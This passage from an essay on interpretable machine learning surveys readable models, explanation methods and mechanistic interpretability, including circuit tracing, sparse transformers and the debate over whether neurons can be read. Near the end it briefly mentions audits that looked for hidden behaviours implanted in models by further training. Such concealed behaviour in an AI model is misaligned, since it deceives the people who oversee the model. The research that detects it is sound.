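In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further and claim that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even to replace a deep neural network. The court and credit examples do not support such a broad claim.

### Why a simple model may be nearly as good

Rudin's explanation for these results is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

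Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

When data is limited, many different models usually perform almost equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because a large set could consist entirely of unreadable models.

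The argument is most convincing when outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a group makes up a share q of the population, and each member has a probability p of being arrested. A model that predicts the less likely outcome for the whole group loses

q × |2p − 1|

in accuracy. If the group is 10% of the population and p is 52%, the loss is only 0.4 percentage points, so a short rule can get this group wrong and still be in the Rashomon set. If p is 99%, the loss is 9.8 points. Arrests and loan defaults depend on many things that nobody records, so there may be many groups with nearly even odds. A photograph usually settles whether it shows a dog, and a model that misses fine distinctions between pictures loses accuracy on every one of them. This may be why short rules can compete on court records but not on raw pixels.

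Restricting a model can also make its results more dependable. Rudin and Carlson give a standard theorem, in which N is the number of models the algorithm could have chosen, n is the number of training records and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 records and δ at 5%, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that a model chosen from a million rule lists will do at most 2.9 percentage points worse on new cases than on the old ones. If the model is chosen from 2^1000 models, the limit rises to 18.7 points. This is only an upper limit, so the theorem does not predict that complicated models will fail, and they often do much better than the limit. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

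### Additive models

A reader can plot each feature's term in an additive model as a curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Microsoft Research developed, is a modern version. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works. The algorithm takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to the errors the model still makes, using age alone. It adds the result to the curve for age, moves on to the next feature, and goes round all the features many times. It then adds terms for selected pairs of features:

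g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant and g converts the outcome to a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a probability. Like a large forest, the model contains thousands of trees, but each tree in the first sum uses only one feature. The trees for age therefore add up to one curve, which the computer stores as a lookup table. A forest does not simplify this way because each of its trees mixes several features.

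Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a comparison on three datasets. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. XGBoost is a widely used black box made of many decision trees.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable Boosting Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
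| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The figures come from the documentation of InterpretML, the package that contains the Explainable Boosting Machine, so its developers had an interest in the model performing well. The model's lead over logistic regression on the heart disease data is well within the margin of error.

Other comparisons show that some readable models perform much worse than black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost 0.815. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. Decision trees scored 0.932 on that second dataset, but on a third they scored 0.448 against 0.638 for XGBoost. The paper's own model stayed within about 0.06 of XGBoost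 on all seven. However, it gets its features from a sparse autoencoder inside a neural network, so a reader has to check that the features match their descriptions.

Whether transparency reduces accuracy depends on which type of readable model an engineer tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. Models optimised to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

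### Explaining a black box or replacing it

A bank that wants one curve per feature can fit an additive model, or it can train a black box and draw the curves with a method like SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much each option loses. To turn SHAP into a predictor, they averaged the SHAP values for age across cases with similar ages to get a curve for age, and did the same for every other feature. For a new case, they read the height of each curve at the case's value for that feature and added the heights and a constant. They fitted nothing else, so the predictor's success depends on the explanation.

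They also tested partial dependence, which sets one feature to the same value for everybody, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. On datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
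| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model's score is slightly lower than the black boxes', by 0.017. The gap could be larger against the best black box for each dataset, since 0.917 is an average over four types. Someone who has only the SHAP curves can predict outcomes about as well as someone with the additive model, so the curves don't give them the benefit of the black box's extra accuracy.

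Selbæk and Hammer prove a theorem that helps to explain this. When the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive approximation to the model. Suppose a model has two independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and its output is

2x₁ + x₁x₂

The partial dependence curve for x₁ is 2x₁, and the one for x₂ is flat at zero. Together they account for 80% of the variance in the output, and the interaction between x₁ and x₂ accounts for the other 20%. Changing x₂ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x₁ is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x₁ is −1, but a reader of the curves would conclude that x₂ has no effect. A directly fitted additive model would also ignore x₂, but then x₂ would have no effect on anyone's score, whereas the black box's output still depends on the interaction that the curves leave out.

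On real data, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. When the researchers shuffled the heights along each curve, the rebuilt predictor did worse than always guessing the average, so the curves contain information about the models. The study supports Rudin's advice for anyone who would look only at curves like these, but it also supports keeping the black box where a small gain in accuracy matters more than being able to follow the decision.

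*An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2023) compared two ways of producing rules. GLocalX merged explanations of a random forest's individual decisions into a single list of rules, while JRip learned rules directly from the data without access to the forest. On all four datasets, JRip's rules were more accurate and agreed with the forest more often. On the income data, they were 83.9% accurate and agreed with the forest on 95.7% of cases, compared with 76.2% and 94.2% for GLocalX, though JRip needed 28 rules instead of 10.

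The comparison was not quite even, because JRip learned from 80% of the records while GLocalX worked from explanations of 20%. Mahya and Fürnkranz also compared additive models with an explanation method called MAPLE. In their table, MAPLE had higher fidelity on the bank data and higher accuracy on credit card fraud. The additive models won the other comparisons, although the paper says they won on every dataset. Both sets of scores came from multiplying each feature by a single overall weight, which discards the shape of the additive model's curves.

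These results support training a readable model directly, but they do not make JRip's rules an explanation of the forest. JRip's and GLocalX's rules both had high fidelity, yet they were very different. JRip relied on marital status where GLocalX used age and working hours. JRip could agree with the forest 95.7% of the time because both had learned from the same population.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from biopharmaceutical research. Black-box ensembles of many models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but the loss of accuracy from using the readable models was limited.

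### Equally accurate models with different reasons

If the Rashomon set contains one readable model, it may contain several that disagree. Suppose everyone in a lender's records has the same number of credit cards, x₁, as store cards, x₂. The following risk scores then fit the records equally well:

4x₁, 4x₂, 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 6x₁ − 2x₂

Cancelling a store card leaves an applicant's score unchanged in the first model, lowers it by 4 in the second and by 2 in the third, and raises it by 2 in the fourth. All four models are white boxes that show the actual reasons for their scores, but the data don't favour any one of them over the others.

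This happens with real additive models too. In 2021, Chang and colleagues compared several algorithms for fitting them and found that models with similar accuracy could have noticeably different curves. In another example, Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an Explainable Boosting Machine on the income data to reduce the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women. Sex fell from fourth to tenth in feature importance, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They conclude that the tuned model relies less on sex. The model may still get some of the same information from marital status, which a reader can check by looking at the curve for that feature.

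A bank with such a model can give an applicant the true reason for her score, but another accurate model might have scored her for a different reason, and the curves don't necessarily show what causes people to default.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

An X-ray has no ready-made columns such as age or income. In a concept bottleneck model, a network creates them. Koh and colleagues, who studied these models in 2020, used them to grade arthritis in X-rays of knees. People first label the training images with concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A network learns to score each concept from the image, and a second, usually simpler model predicts the grade from the scores alone:

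image → concept scores → grade

A doctor can then read the scores behind a prediction. If the network has missed a bone spur, she can correct the score for it and rerun the second step.

This works only if the scores measure what their labels name. Suppose the bottleneck has a score for bone spurs but none for narrowing, although the grade depends on both. If engineers train the two steps together, training rewards anything that makes the final grade more accurate. The network may learn to output 0.9 for spurs with narrowing and 0.7 for spurs without it, and the second step may learn to predict "severe" when the score is above 0.8. A doctor will take both scores to mean that spurs are present, so when she sees 0.9 and "severe", she will think the spurs decided the grade, when the narrowing did. And if she raises a 0.7 to 1 because the spur is unmistakable, the model will wrongly grade a patient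 without narrowing as "severe".

Researchers call this leakage, because a score passes information to the final step that its name doesn't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that learned concept scores contain such information and that the obvious fixes don't fully remove it. Engineers can round every score to 0 or 1, which removes any extra information in the decimals. But the network may still score a spur as 1 in a borderline image mainly because the joint is narrow. Engineers can also train the second step on the concept labels people gave, so that it never learns to use the decimals in the network's scores. The model then loses whatever accuracy the leak provided, unless its designers add the missing concept.

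A bottleneck model that matches a black box's accuracy using a short list of concepts may therefore get part of that accuracy from leakage. Even without leakage, only the second step is transparent. The network that scores the concepts is as hard to interpret as any other, and might score bone spurs using a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

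For images, Rudin proposes a prototype network. During training, a special layer picks out parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how similar parts of it are to each of these prototypes, then scores each class by a weighted sum of the similarities. In one of her examples, the network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Rudin stresses that the network actually computes its classification from these similarities. She reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, citing work she did with the designers.

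The similarity scores do determine the class, but "similar" refers to a distance between lists of numbers that the earlier layers produce. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this distance may not match what people see. Small, deliberate changes to an image could make the network give high similarity scores to parts that look nothing alike to a person. Image compression, which leaves traces that people hardly notice, could also distort the scores. A reader who sees two birds' heads side by side will naturally assume that the network compared the shape of the beak or the colour of the crown, but the display shows only that the network rated the two patches as similar, not why.

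### The dispute over attention weights

In a language model, attention multiplies each word's list of numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, and many researchers displayed them to explain which words mattered. This seems safer than using a separate explanation method because the weights are part of the computation.

But the weights can change without affecting the result. If two words have the same list of numbers, v, then

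0.9v + 0.1v = 0.1v + 0.9v = v

One set of attention weights makes the first word look important, and the other makes the second word look important. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found something similar in trained models and concluded that attention is not explanation. On several tasks, they could often replace the attention weights with very different ones and hardly change the prediction. The original weights also agreed only loosely with importance scores computed from derivatives.

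In a reply the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, so there might be no trained model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different weights, and found that how well this worked depended on the dataset. They also argued that finding a second set of weights does not prove the first set played no part in the prediction.

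The model did multiply by the weights it displayed, but those weights do not establish which words were responsible for its output. By the time a network weights the word "good" in "not a good film", the numbers representing "good" may already include information from "not". A high weight on "good" accurately describes that one step, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the word "good" itself was responsible.

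### A language model with labelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a language model with 8 billion parameters that resembles a very large concept bottleneck. The company released it in February 2026 as the first inherently interpretable language model. Inside the model, information reaches the output through about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in advance, another 100,000 or so that the model learned for itself, and a residual pathway for whatever is left. The last step is a weighted sum, so the score of each possible next token is exactly

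Σ (concept's activation × its weight for that token) + residual

Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to the scores, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. It also reports that the model performs better on average than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two models from 2023, and used less computing for training. In June 2026, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claimed that capability and interpretability both improve as such models grow. The company made all of these measurements itself.

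In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the writer suggests that the model is essentially an ordinary one with a sparse autoencoder before the last step, and that Guide Labs trained the autoencoder's activations to match concept labels. If so, the model might look interpretable even though the concepts it displays have no real effect on its decisions. The writer did not test this.

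The objection seems too strong for the last step, because if the score is a weighted sum, changing a concept's activation must change the score. The weakness in the knee example remains, though, because the activation for "genetics" might also carry unrelated information. The residual bypasses the concepts, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through interpretable concepts. The 84% also includes concepts that the model learned for itself. Nobody could work through a sum of 133,000 terms by hand, and the layers that compute the activations remain unexplained. Independent researchers could test for leakage by replacing the activations with people's judgements of which concepts a text contains, and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

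### What "white-box transformer" means

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, networks built from layers that include attention. In 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced a "white-box transformer" called CRATE. They meant that they had derived its architecture from a mathematical goal. A transformer for images cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. If Z stands for all these lists, CRATE's layers should increase

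R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to record the lists to a fixed precision. Rᶜ is roughly the number needed when each list lies near one of several simple subspaces, U. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero numbers, and λ sets how much that count matters. The total is high when the patches fall into compact, distinct groups and most of their numbers are zero. A step that reduces Rᶜ looks much like attention, and a second step in each layer pushes small numbers to zero.

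The derivation shows what each layer is for, but not what the numbers that training sets in U and the other matrices stand for. If a trained CRATE network labels a photograph "dog", a person still cannot work out from the formula why it did so, so the network remains a black box.

### Transformers with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make a language model's whole computation readable. OpenAI, their employer, presented the work in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* in November 2025. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a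 concept over many units.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

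The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a programmer could follow every step. One unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the model closes the text with a double or single mark.

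A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a simple list of 10 tokens with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested one with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages 2/40 = 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple list. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on long lists and found this mistake. They could also make the model treat a simple list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

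These predictions are good evidence that the description is faithful, because they concern errors on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The other evidence is weaker. Removing the units in the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, but the researchers admit that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some units in more complicated circuits still served several functions.

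*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, where most weights are nonzero. Even so, a list of what each weight does would not explain the whole model, any more than a list of a random forest's tests would explain the forest.

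Transparency has much greater drawbacks here than it does for models trained on tables of records. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the approach to produce models as capable as the leading ones.

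The researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. The same procedure had a smaller effect on a task about when a line of code should end in a colon.

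## Reverse-engineering trained neural networks

Gao and colleagues got readable circuits by restricting their networks during training. Almost all networks now in use were trained without such restrictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these networks by working out their steps from their weights and activations. A surrogate only copies the network's outputs. If researchers could instead write down the network's own steps in a form people can follow, they would have turned a black box into a white box after training. They have come closest with very small networks.

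### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

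The network adds by turning numbers into angles. For some whole number k, it represents a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. The last step gives every possible answer c a score of

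cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of 113, and the angle is a whole number of turns.

A single value of k leaves too little difference between the candidates' scores. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 in the example, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. So the network does the calculation for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

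Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights as well as in the outputs. The matrix that turns the last hidden units into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. The district surrogate would fail a test like this, because removing the district from the arrests model does not change its output.

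They could also watch the algorithm form during training. The network was building up its five frequencies well before it started to get new pairs right, but its accuracy on new pairs showed no progress for thousands of rounds. The sudden improvement came while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula adds slightly more accurately than the network, so it is not exactly what the network computes. In Sullivan's terms, this looks like a harmless idealization, because the part the formula leaves out doesn't help the network add. Anyone who knows trigonometry can follow the formula, so there is a good case for calling this network a white box.

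### Choosing the right coordinates

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the dense mixture of frequencies found in networks that multiply modulo 113 came from the analysis. Researchers had analysed these networks with the same sines and cosines, and the mixture suggested a less readable algorithm, which at first made multiplication seem much harder to explain.

Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a suitably chosen base, so we can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and take the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* reorders the numbers by their position in such a list, the network's representation reduces to a few frequencies. The network turns multiplication into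 addition and then adds by rotation.

So a researcher who fails to find a readable description may have looked in the wrong coordinates. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difficulty of understanding large networks comes from the networks and how much from the methods.

A correct description of one network may also be wrong about the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes 2023 work by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, who called the rotation method the "clock" algorithm and found that other networks learn a different one, which they called "pizza". A network can also run several algorithms in parallel. Like the two clerks who got 5,050 by different steps, these networks reach the same answers by different methods, and only someone who looks inside can tell which method a given network uses.

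### Turning understanding into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured understanding of a model by how much computation it saves in proving the model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then tried to prove how accurate each one was. A computer can run all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and find the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without any understanding of the network.

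The researchers reverse-engineered one of the networks and found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Any number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. Given 20, 20, 20 and 21, the network gives the 21 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of its attention, slightly more than the three 20s get combined. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. They then checked that the other 150 networks worked in the same way.

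Each of their proofs combines a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from the network's weights, and the argument shows that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, for any network of this design. The researchers measure the proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does. They call the proof tight if the number is close to the true accuracy.

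A program that relies on the explanation can skip most of the inputs. In one proof, the program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The network's results on these provably limit how badly it can do on the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
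| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less, although the networks are just as accurate. A proof has to assume the worst possible behavior from any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. If three parts each disturb a score by up to 1, the disturbances may mostly cancel in practice, but unless someone knows why, the proof has to allow for a total of 3. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and see them as a key obstacle because they build up from one component to the next. One of their short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

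These proofs have an advantage over the usual tests of an explanation, because a false explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee, not a false one. But a weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. The explanation may be right about everything important and omit a lot of small noise. Gross and colleagues report suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. However, their networks had a single layer without the usual blocks of hidden units, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

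### Superposition

Large networks have to handle many tasks, but the number of neurons (hidden units) can limit how many concepts they represent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept had its own neuron. Researchers have proposed that networks get round this limit by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with more patterns than neurons. They call this superposition.

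Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C give −0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 detects only A. If B and C are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0). The tests for B and C then each give 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the network misses both concepts. The arrangement therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

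Someone who studied the first neuron on its own would see it respond positively to A and negatively to B and C, though the three may be unrelated. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. A well-known one in an image model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that they had to separate the meanings mixed together in neurons before they could understand a network, and trained sparse autoencoders to do it.

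### Tracing circuits in a language model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related tool to trace how a language model produces a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first build a replacement model. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step and a block of neurons called an MLP. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. The researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

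Next, they adapt the replacement to a single prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the replacement doesn't have to compute them. They also measure the features' error at each layer and word, and add it back as an error term.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. The researchers draw these influences as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next word and remove the parts that have little effect.

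For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features in the original model with that of features for California. The model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, though the graph may leave out other routes to "Austin".

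The replacement model is itself a surrogate, because researchers train it to imitate another network. It has to match the original's internal activations layer by layer, which is more demanding than matching outputs. But it can still compute those activations differently, just as the district rule produced the same flags as the arrests rule.

It is also a rather inaccurate surrogate. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, though this is far better than chance given how many words the model can choose from.

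The replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt only because the researchers use error terms to add back whatever the features miss. If the features supplied only 1 of the 10 points in the score for "Austin", the error terms would supply the other 9, and the match would still be exact. The graph shows that the error terms affect the answer, but it cannot show what they mean or where they come from. The researchers also take the attention patterns as given, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

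Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples come from this successful quarter, so we cannot use them to predict how well the method will work on a new prompt. Circuit tracing also did not help the auditor in *Pando*.

### Several circuits for the same network

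Even a complete circuit with no error terms might be only one of many that fit. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of them computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps:

(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that each reproduced its outputs perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in more than 500 ways. They also chose algorithms first and then looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

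In the same year, Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about this second approach. Researchers using the approach propose an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as "the state is Texas", and a mapping from the network's activations to that step. They change the step, translate the change back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

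Sutter and colleagues showed that if the mapping can be any function, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm. Different inputs nearly always produce different activations, so a complicated mapping can identify each input and assign it whatever value the algorithm needs. To translate a change back, the mapping only has to select activations that lead to the desired output. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", though the models couldn't do the task. As with the sparse autoencoders that found readable features in random networks, the structure came from the analysis rather than from training.

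Researchers can reply by restricting the mapping. A mapping that can only add up activations with fixed weights has little room to compute the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption needs its own evidence. There is such evidence for modular addition, where the network's own output matrix also extracts the sines and cosines by adding up activations with fixed weights.

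Another reply is that researchers may not need a unique explanation. If two circuits both predict what a network will do after an engineer edits it, they are equally useful to the engineer. But they are not equally useful to a rejected loan applicant if one circuit uses her income and the other uses her address.

Researchers can also rule out some rival explanations by switching units on and off, as in the loan network with two internal copies of the same fact. This is practical for a network that adds two numbers, but in a model with billions of weights they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions.

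### The dispute over readable neurons

Anthropic's method assumes that single neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had helped create it as one of the researchers who first presented the cat-and-car neuron as evidence that one neuron can have unrelated meanings, but he now argues that they misread that neuron.

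He says that the neuron detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car can have. It also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures have an explanation like this. Neurons grow offshoots during training. For example, one that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He also retrained the image model with a better architecture and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

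Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit counts neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one examines.

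In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model, though the standard for "interpretable" may also have changed.

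Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The objection is serious because a vague enough description can fit almost any collection of examples. A description is more convincing when someone writes it down and then uses it to predict new cases.

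### Predicting what a neuron will do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate a neuron, and was right 95% of the time. But the alternatives were random passages, which are easy to distinguish from texts about a specific topic. For a neuron that activates on texts about Colorado, for example, texts about Wyoming would have been a harder test.

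In a more demanding experiment, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies only to strong activations, which account for most of a neuron's influence. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

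In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by defining a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It seems to have two unrelated meanings if we look at the inputs, but only one if we look at the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

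Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses for neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

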